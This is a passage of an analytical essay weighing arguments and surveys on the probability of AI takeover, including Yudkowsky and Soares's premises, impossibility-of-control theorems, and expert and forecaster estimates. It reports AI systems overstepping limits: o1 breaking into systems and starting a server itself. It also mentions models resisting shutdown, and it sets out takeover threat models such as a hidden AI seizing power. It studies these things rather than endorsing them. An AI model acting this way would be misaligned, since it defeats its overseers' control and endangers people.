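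Experience alone can't yet support a figure as low as 1%. If each system able to take over had a 1% chance of turning hostile, 300 in a row would still behave well about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So we would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, and no system able to take over has existed yet. Optimists therefore have to rely on theory, or on weaker systems being a good guide to stronger ones.

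If they are a good guide, a few per cent is a reasonable estimate. Cheap and easy alignment would help even with careless developers, who would gain little by skipping it. But Belrose and Pope's 1% is for extinction, so their figure for takeover could be higher, and people who share much of their outlook can give much higher estimates. One commenter on Byrnes's post hopes that roughly human-level systems can improve safety research, yet suggests something like a 15% risk of catastrophe from those systems themselves on the default course.

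### Does takeover need an intelligence explosion?

Thorstad, who also doubts that AI systems would pursue power to catastrophic lengths, separately objects to the speed of progress that some arguments assume. The singularity hypothesis holds that recursive self-improvement will keep accelerating until AI systems are far more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that should start with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence, though he does not call it physically impossible.

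Most of the evidence he finds points the other way. Research tends to get harder as it goes on because the easy discoveries are made first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research became 18 times less productive, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years or so only because companies added far more people and money. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI systems that do research will face it too.

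He also argues that adding computing power yields less and less intelligence. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

That argument depends on the unit of measurement. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means about 100 to 1. So when a player's rating rises linearly, their odds of beating a fixed opponent, which are also a natural measure of skill, rise exponentially. Thorstad invites his critics to find a plausible measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth, and METR has since found one in the length of the longest software tasks AI can complete. This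 doesn't refute him, because developers were also using rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and the measure covers only software.

Bales and colleagues think that neither side has made a fully convincing case. They share Thorstad's wish for more evidence, but point out that improvement only has to feed on itself for long enough to reach systems far more capable than us, and that each round could take years of trial and error. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supports Thorstad on the most extreme growth curves. Growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each round of improvement takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. But growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, a possibility that has been neglected. So Bostrom's 18-month model could easily be wrong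 and progress could still be too fast for people to keep up.

Even if Thorstad is right, Carlsmith's argument could still hold, because it doesn't assume an intelligence explosion. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic argument needs one to explain how a single system could outrun every rival before anyone reacted. Thorstad acknowledges this difference, but replies that anyone making an argument like Carlsmith's has more to prove. If progress is slower, rival systems have time to compete, people have time to learn, and the AI has to seize power with ordinary means such as money and hacking instead of near-magical abilities. These are good reasons to lower the estimate for a slow takeover, but they don't determine how much to lower it.

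An example shows why that matters. Imagine someone who gives a 40% chance to an intelligence explosion and a 30% chance of takeover if it happens, but only a 5% chance of takeover otherwise:

P(takeover) = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15

After reading Thorstad, this person cuts the chance of an explosion to 2%, and the total drops sharply to about 5.5% (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.05). Nearly all of what remains comes from the slow route, which the argument about growth does not address. To get below 1%, this person would also need a different argument, one that cut the chance of a slow takeover from 5% to about 0.4%. On its own, Thorstad's case can bring a high estimate down to roughly the chance of takeover that a person already expected from slower progress. Some people put that chance at a few per cent and others at just under half.

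### The record of failed predictions

People have predicted disaster many times and been wrong. Thorstad recalls a calculation in a famous 1960 paper that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if growth continued on the same trend. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now about eight billion. Floridi cites the engineer Robert Metcalfe, who predicted in 1995 that the internet would collapse the following year and promised to eat his words if it didn't. In 1997 he blended the article and drank it. A sceptic might say that, given this record, we should start by assigning a very low probability to any new prediction of disaster.

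The rule of succession gives a rough idea of how low this chance is. If something has failed to happen in *n* comparable cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at 1/(*n* + 2). A hundred failed prophecies would give about 1%, and ten would give about 8%. But it is hard to decide which cases are comparable. *n* would be enormous if it included every sect that ever announced the end of the world, but small if it included only dated forecasts that machines would take control. Butler's warning can't count as a failure because it gave no date, and Turing's can't yet count as one because his thousand years have hardly begun.

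The record is also biased, because nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. This bias matters less for takeovers that leave survivors, who could remember the warning. Floridi's list of bad forecasts includes optimistic ones, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be solved within two years. The list shows that experts are poor at predicting technology, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions that a technology will stay harmless.

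Floridi himself supplies the best objection to relying only on the record of false alarms. A colleague once told him that people used to think flying was impossible and were wrong, so we should take superintelligence seriously. Floridi replied that this reasoning was far too permissive, because one could put anything in place of superintelligence, including immortality. Arguing that this alarm must be false because earlier ones were is just as permissive, since one could dismiss any danger that way, including a real one. The Next Web (2016) made the obvious reply to Floridi, that something which hasn't happened yet may still happen, but then argued no better than he did by claiming that the relentless progress of computer chips made the danger common sense.

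It is still right to start with a low probability, and someone who knows nothing else can justify a figure below 1%. But the estimate has to change with the evidence. Suppose we start at 1% and then learn something ten times as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9%. It is debatable whether experiments in which models resist shutdown are evidence that strong, but the fate of Metcalfe's article has no bearing on that question.

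### What is left when an argument fails

Refuting the argument for an intelligence explosion removes a reason to expect takeover, but it doesn't show that takeover is improbable. A court that discredits the only witness against a defendant likewise loses its reason to convict without learning that the defendant was somewhere else at the time. Someone who expected takeover only because of the intelligence explosion, and then stops believing in it, should adopt whatever probability the remaining evidence supports, which may be low.

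In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks that many people wrongly conclude that AI poses no existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. The greater danger, he suggests, may be the power that such systems would give to whoever used them, and an argument against takeover does not reduce that danger.

The sceptics' arguments are stronger together because they apply to different steps. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI able to take over arrives this century, a 15% chance that training leaves some of it with goals that lead it to try, and a 30% chance that nobody stops it. Multiplying these gives a 2.7% chance of takeover. None of these figures is extreme, and a reader who found Belrose and Pope or the checkpoints only half convincing could accept them all. Superforecasters have tended to give low figures too. An estimate under 1% would need, for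 instance, a 5% chance of bad goals instead of 15%, which requires a lot of confidence in training methods that nobody has tried on such systems.

A total of 2.7% is also close to Carlsmith's first estimate of about 5%, which he reached by the same method and considered alarming. By either estimate, takeover is improbable.

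## Can takeover be shown to be nearly certain?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think estimates of a few per cent are far too low. They believe that if anyone builds superintelligence in the near future, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Finding serious problems with every way of avoiding this outcome would not establish that it is nearly certain, because a single one with a 20% chance of success would limit the probability of disaster to at most 80%.

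Other writers have tried to show that takeover is nearly certain. Some argue mathematically that nobody can ever control a superintelligent system, and others point out that even a small yearly risk adds up over centuries.

### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* gives a shorter version of the case. The institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

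Suppose that someone has built a superintelligent system with methods like today's. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The system will persistently pursue long-term goals.
2. Those goals will differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. The best way for it to achieve them will leave no room for people.
4. It will be able to defeat humanity.
5. Its developers won't get a second try, because the first failure with a system this powerful will be fatal.
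6. Therefore everyone will die.

MIRI supports premise 1 by arguing that a system doing long tasks in an unpredictable world must keep working around obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent spoils its plan. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's example of OpenAI's o1 model, which had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, so o1 found an open port and started the server itself.

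Premise 2 rests on how developers make these systems. Nobody writes a system's goals by hand or can read them from the numbers that training adjusts. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Yudkowsky's analogy to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because sugary food contained energy. People now make sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes a similar example that Yudkowsky and Soares invented, in which developers train a chatbot called Mink to keep users chatting. Once superintelligent, Mink might prefer artificial conversation partners and have no further use for people.

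The third premise is a strong form of instrumental convergence, in which a system takes even the matter and energy that people need to live. People could also build a rival superintelligence, which gives the system a reason to remove them. Even a system that people couldn't threaten might build so many factories that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

For premise 4, MIRI asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than we do. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer. For premise 5, tests on a system that can't take over may reveal little about what it would do if it could. Similarly, giving a politician power in a board game while they know you're watching wouldn't show you whether they would abuse real power.

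A weaker version of each premise would be enough to show that the risk is serious:

| Subject of the premise | Enough for a serious risk | Needed for near-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent goals | Some superintelligent systems will have them | Almost every one will |
| Training | Some attempts will produce goals that nobody intended | Almost every attempt will, however careful the developer |
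| Conflict with people | Some unintended goals are incompatible with human survival | Almost every unintended goal is |
| Defeating humanity | The system could overcome some of the defences people might have | It could overcome almost every defence, including other AI systems |
| Second chances | Some fatal mistakes will escape notice until it is too late | Almost every programme of earlier tests will miss at least one |

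If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has only a 59% chance. For the conclusion to reach 95%, the premises have to average about 99%. Yudkowsky would warn that people who avoid extreme probabilities get totals that are too low, and he might be right. But he and Soares then need arguments strong enough to justify extreme probabilities.

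The argument supports only a conditional probability of takeover, given that someone builds superintelligence with present methods, so a reader can accept all of it without thinking that takeover is nearly certain. If the chance that anyone does this is 50%, the probability of disaster by this route is at most 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people can still prevent the disaster, and wrote their book to persuade them to do so.

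The claim is also limited to methods similar to today's. MIRI expects that safer ways to build such systems exist in principle, but it doesn't expect anyone to find them soon. It is unclear how different a method would have to be to fall outside "anything remotely like current techniques". If every method that failed counted as too similar to today's, the claim would be true by definition.

### From unintended goals to no survivors

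The sucralose example supports the claim that training can produce goals that developers did not intend, but it is weaker evidence that almost every such goal would be fatal to us. A taste for sweet things is still related to nutrition, and most people who have it eat well enough to live.

MIRI also argues that most possible goals would be very bad for people, so an AI system is likely to end up with bad ones. As with the theorems about random reward functions, this follows only if training produces goals more or less at random. MIRI's better argument is that developers correct a system's behaviour without changing its underlying goals. This may well be true of current methods, but for takeover to be nearly certain, it would also have to be true of nearly every method that a developer might use on a superintelligent system.

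Near-certain extinction also requires that the system care almost nothing about people. If it valued them even slightly, it could keep them alive while barely setting back its other goals. MIRI compares people to horses, which lost their economic value when cars arrived. People turned surplus horses into glue, and the survival of the rest depended on how fond people were of them. But tens of millions of horses are alive today, so even a little fondness can keep many of them alive. Transformer's *Book Review* makes a related objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares don't convincingly explain why people keep monkeys around.

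Their example of orangutans is a partial answer. As AI Frontiers summarises it, most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy the animals' forests for the land. Orangutans are endangered but not extinct, and they have no say in what happens to them. These comparisons therefore make a better case for disempowerment than for extinction. If an AI system kept people alive in a comfortable reserve, the book's title would be wrong, but the system would still have taken over.

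Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. We can be sure that Stockfish will beat any human without knowing which moves it will play, and they think the same is true of superintelligence. But in chess the two sides start with equal forces. A grandmaster who began with an extra queen should usually beat Stockfish, and people would begin with nearly all the power stations, factories and armies. MIRI would reply that a superintelligent system could choose when to start, and would make itself indispensable or undetectable first. That is a good reason to think the system could win, but for takeover to be nearly certain, the system would have to stay hidden or trusted until it was ready in almost every case.

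### Does gradual progress give people more than one try?

*More Was Possible* is Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk. Collier also worries about superintelligent AI, but she thinks near-certain doom depends on a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves continuously, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares give fast takeoff only two sentences in their introduction.

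Collier also complains that new evidence never seems to change their conclusion. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would design AI by hand, and he expected its values to become alien as it rapidly improved itself. Now that developers grow AI systems through training, he and Soares cite the training as a reason to expect alien values. This doesn't refute their conclusion, since both arguments could be good. But Collier is right that training on human writing might also make a system's values *less* alien, and that developers have largely fixed some of the failures the book describes. For instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot once told a journalist it loved him and sent him hostile messages when he rejected it, but such hostility is now very rare.

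Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. Max Harms of MIRI defends him in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, pointing out that the AI in the book's fictional takeover can't improve itself much until people have lost control. He compares humanity to people who detect an asteroid when there is time for only one mission to stop it. They already have spacecraft and useful experience, but if the mission fails, everyone dies. On this view, research on today's systems is relevant but not sufficient.

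In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier accepted that the review had overstated the point. Collier still thinks the argument requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

Harms is right that slow progress doesn't make failure reversible, but having only one try doesn't make failure nearly certain. The Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon on their first attempt, with no hope of rescue if they got stuck there, after earlier missions had tested nearly everything except the landing itself. NASA's engineers understood the physics far better than anyone now understands neural networks, and they didn't face an opponent that might try to outwit them. The chance of success therefore depends on how well people understand the problem by the time they face it, and nobody can be nearly certain about that without predicting how research will go.

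The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the danger seriously and has suggested a range of 1% to 40% for the risk of takeover, also reviewed the book. He argues that developers have tools that evolution lacked, that alignment need not be perfect, and that developers can test systems in many situations. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that the tools exist and that alignment can be imperfect, but doubts that the tools would be enough in a race to build superintelligence. He imagines a ruler who feels safe because his general receives only one new soldier a day. The slow increase doesn't protect the ruler, because watching the general while he has too few soldiers for a coup can't show how he will behave once he has enough.

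MacAskill answered that Bensinger still hadn't justified such confidence. Even if today's research is insufficient, he argued, we can't be sure that all the work done before superintelligence arrives will be insufficient too, since AI systems of roughly human ability may help with it. Bensinger expects such help to achieve almost nothing. He says that researchers mostly find shallow fixes, such as safeguards that stop working when a user switches to Portuguese. He adds that an AI system too weak to notice that its goals conflict with ours is probably too weak to solve the problem.

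Bensinger gives good reasons for pessimism, but MacAskill has the stronger argument on whether takeover is nearly certain. The comparison with the general also suggests a lower probability. Many generals command enough soldiers to overthrow their governments, but most never try. They share many values with their fellow citizens, which an AI system might not, and other officers watch them. Still, power and the opportunity to use it don't by themselves make betrayal nearly certain.

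Alexander's main complaint is about the fictional takeover. In the story, a company discovers a technique that makes its AI, Sable, much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, and Sable becomes dangerous during a single 16-hour run. Alexander says this invention conveniently supplies the sudden jump that more moderate people doubt. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should have either defended such a jump as likely or not relied on it. Bensinger replies that they based the run on a real system, OpenAI's o3, and that the field regularly makes advances of that size. That makes the story more plausible, but a plausible story shows only that *some* paths lead to disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the other paths do too, which no single story could establish.

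Their proposal to halt the development of superintelligence could be defended without claiming that takeover is nearly certain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who also work at MIRI, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a worldwide halt. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and require monitoring of large collections of AI chips. Bensinger says MIRI cares far more about agreement on measures like these than about agreement on exactly how high the risk is.

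### Is control mathematically impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to present methods. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and argues that people will never be able to fully control superintelligence by any method. One of his arguments, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is that no system can carry out every possible order. If a system is given the order "Disobey!" and obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order said.

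That is correct, but people only need a system that reliably follows a much smaller set of orders, such as "stop", not contradictory ones. Yampolskiy also argues that nobody has proved that control is possible, and that the burden of proof should fall on the people building these systems. That may be a good rule for regulators, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't prove that it's impossible.

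Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues offer an actual theorem in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They imagine a checker that examines any program before it runs and correctly determines whether it would harm people. They prove that no such checker can exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that the checker exists.
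2. Take any program *P* that does no harm while it runs, and for which we want to know whether it ever stops.
3. Write a new program that first runs *P* and then, if *P* stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if and only if *P* stops.
5. So by examining the new program, the checker would tell us whether *P* stops. Since we could do this for every such *P*, we would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

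The theorem is that no single procedure gives the right answer for *every* program. It doesn't show that there is any particular program whose safety nobody can establish, let alone that every advanced AI system is such a program. Almost the same proof shows that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "hello". Yet beginners write programs that print "hello", and it is easy to see that they work. Proofs about more complicated software are possible too. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its code meets its specification.

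A checker can also be useful without answering every question. It could approve only programs it can prove safe. It would then never approve a harmful program, though it would reject some harmless ones, and developers would have to build systems it could approve. Similarly, engineers have no method for predicting whether an arbitrary heap of steel will carry traffic, so they design bridges they can analyse.

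Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that a superintelligent system can run any program, including those no checker can judge. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and its owner can still limit which programs it runs and what those programs can reach. A superintelligent system might be clever enough to exploit flaws in such limits, but the theorem doesn't address how clever the system is or whether the limits have flaws.

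In practice, proving an advanced AI system safe may still be too hard. Nobody has done it for a large neural network, and nobody knows how to define "harm to people" precisely enough for a proof. But a system can be safe without a proof, just as most pilots are safe although nobody can prove that a given pilot will never crash a plane on purpose. Without a proof, the risk could be anywhere from tiny to overwhelming. To conclude that takeover is nearly certain, someone would have to argue that even a tiny risk adds up to near-certainty if it lasts long enough.

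### Small risks over a long time

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make an argument of this kind against oversight, one of their four survival stories. People and shutdown switches are fallible, so some risk always remains. For humanity to survive for thousands of years, oversight would have to work almost perfectly, a requirement that Cappelen and colleagues call the Perfection Barrier.

If the risk of disaster is *p* in each year that it has not already happened, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of disaster within *n* years is:

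P(disaster within *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This formula gives the earlier figure of 63% over a century when the risk is a constant 1% a year. Even a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 95% over 3,000 years. To have a 90% chance of surviving that long, people would have to keep the risk below about one in 28,000 a year.

The result depends heavily on the risk staying constant. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for the first decade and then halves every ten years. The yearly risks add up to 10 × (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ...), which is 20%. The chance that disaster ever happens is slightly lower, about 18%, because it can happen only once. If the risk fell smoothly instead of in steps, that chance would be about 14%.

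| Yearly risk | Chance of disaster in 100 years | In 1,000 years | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% | Approaches 100% |
| Always 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Approaches 100% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 5% | 7% | Approaches 100%, but extremely slowly |

The last row shows that "nearly certain eventually" can mean very little. The total approaches 100% because the yearly risks add up without limit, but it wouldn't reach even 50% until the universe was vastly older than it is now.

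Cappelen and colleagues question the hope that the risk will keep falling. They grant that AI could help make AI safer, but expect safety methods to fall behind repeatedly, because each new ability could bring a dangerous period before they catch up. If every such period carries a 5% risk of disaster, the total risk is about 51% after 14 periods and 92% after 50. They also worry that successful oversight would tempt developers to build more powerful systems. This fits the record so far, since developers already had useful systems with almost no chance of causing a catastrophe and went on to build stronger ones.

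But we can't infer from a few years of that behaviour what will happen over thousands of years. If each dangerous period were only four-fifths as risky as the one before, the total risk would never exceed about 22%. The dangerous periods might also end, either because AI reached the limits of what is physically possible or because people used safe and powerful AI to prevent anyone from building a dangerous successor. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall quickly, but they don't prove that it won't.

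Uncertainty about the yearly risk also lowers the total. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 1% every year or zero. The average is 0.5% a year, and putting that into the formula gives a 92% chance of disaster over 500 years. But the correct answer is about 50%, because disaster is almost certain in one case and impossible in the other. Surviving for centuries would be evidence that the risk was low.

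AI is also not the only risk that could accumulate over time. Suppose AI had a constant 1% chance a year of destroying humanity, and all other threats combined, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also had a constant 1% chance. Destruction would be almost certain in the long run, but AI would be the cause only about half the time.

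## What probabilities do researchers and forecasters give?

The arguments so far yield a probability of takeover only if someone puts a number on each premise. Several research groups have instead asked experts and forecasters directly how likely a disaster is. For the worst outcomes by 2100, the median answers in the main studies (half of each group answered higher and half lower) range from 0.12% to 25%.

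The questions in the main studies are about extinction, deaths on an enormous scale, or extinction and disempowerment together, but none is about AI takeover as such. The questions also have different deadlines, and some have none.

### Forecasts of mass death

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills more than 10% of people within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the LEAP panel estimated the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe in two possible futures. In the first, progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the second, progress is rapid, and AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

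| Median expert's chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2% estimate assumes slow progress and the 10% estimate assumes rapid progress, so combining them requires the chance of rapid progress. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* quotes an earlier finding that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to judge, in 2030, that progress had most resembled a "rapid" scenario. If we treat this as roughly a 23% chance of rapid progress and count every other future as slow, the risk by 2100 is just under 4% (0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%). Counting futures between slow and rapid separately would presumably raise it a little.

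In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

The panel's median expert also put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's estimated share of the risk is about 30%.

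All these figures concern deaths, however they are caused, so they might include a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI's help but would exclude a takeover that killed nobody.

The panel thinks smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a 31% to 35% chance of one by then. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts here but have given lower ones for extinction, presumably because they doubt that the harm from AI will grow large enough to cause it.

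*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from MIT and the University of Queensland, gives much higher figures for a much shorter period. For the study, 272 experts rated the likelihood and severity of 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in that period. They gave about a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons, or do harm that could kill millions of people.

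The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. A disaster that kills a few million people is more than a hundred times smaller than the LEAP panel's global catastrophe. The MIT study's 24 risks go far beyond takeover. MIT Sloan lists people using AI to hack systems or design bioweapons alongside AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. The risks also overlap. If the 18 were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, which is hard to reconcile with the LEAP forecasts on any definition.

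### What AI safety leaders and AI researchers answered

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees, mostly leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, for the probability that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%; the lowest was 5% and the highest 95%.

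The question didn't specify AI as the cause, though most respondents presumably had it in mind. One was thinking mainly of indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and doubted that this would necessarily make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still largely shaped it, even if today's kind of human no longer existed.

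People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences over timing account for only about 6% of the variation. People who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to build a career on it or attend a summit about it, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think, though it fairly summarizes the views of committed specialists.

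O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed a far broader group for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. They published the results in March 2026 but collected the responses in June and July 2024, before the past two years of progress.

The University College London team asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted the answers into categories. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, while another 4% concerned alignment and control and 1% concerned disempowerment. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%) all came up more often. The team took this as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

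In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the survey team, makes the stronger claim that the survey suggests they are not. But respondents could name only one worry. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% could still have named misinformation, which is already happening. The survey is good evidence that existential risk is not most AI researchers' main worry, but almost no evidence of how probable they think it is.

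It does show that the worry depends on what people expect AI to become. Of the researchers, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Like the MIRI researchers' argument for a halt, this result doesn't give a probability, since a person could favour slowing down because of a 10% risk, a 1% risk or concern about jobs.

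The main source for a probability from a large group of AI researchers is still a survey from autumn 2023. Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

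The question set no deadline and named no mechanism, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that this led one participant to regret taking part. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so the 5% can't be divided between them. Still, the survey shows that concern extended well beyond AI safety specialists. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Even among the 68% who thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, almost half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

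### Superforecasters and AI experts

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They spent several months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to change one another's minds.

The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of argument did little to close the gap. Individual forecasts differed far more than the medians did. Excluding the few participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

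The tournament also asked about global catastrophes caused by AI, using the same definition that LEAP used later. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of one by 2100, and experts gave 12%. In 2026, experts on the LEAP panel gave between 2% and 10%, depending on how fast they were asked to assume AI would progress. The comparison is rough, because the panels contained different people and only the LEAP question was conditional. But there is no sign that four years of rapid progress in AI made the typical expert think a catastrophe more likely.

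In 2023 the same institute ran a smaller study, which it called an adversarial collaboration, to find out why people disagreed about the risk from AI. It had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, study the question together for eight weeks. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so neither figure represents the views of any wider group.

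### What language models answer

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers on 6 November 2026, running every query five times. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Loss of control over AI was the cause given in 88% of the models' answers, rather than malicious people, careless organisations or a race between competitors.

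This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 experts would be, because language models learn from much of the same human writing, including discussions of this question and its published results. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train models to give measured answers on disputed subjects, which could by itself produce a moderate estimate.

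Two of Kauk's results are hard to explain if models simply repeat what people have written. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical figure of 7% for the cheapest models and 13.2% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best guesses but raised their upper limits. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models have some information about their own abilities, but says the data don't establish it. If the estimates tracked what AI can do, newer models might have given higher ones than older models, but they did not.

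### The results side by side

| Study and date of answers | Who answered | What they were asked about | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
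| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | Their single greatest worry about AI | None | No probability; 3.4% of answers named existential risk |
| AI Impacts survey, autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (concerned) |
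| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |
| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 language models | The same as the AI Impacts survey | None | 10% |

### The statements of September 2026

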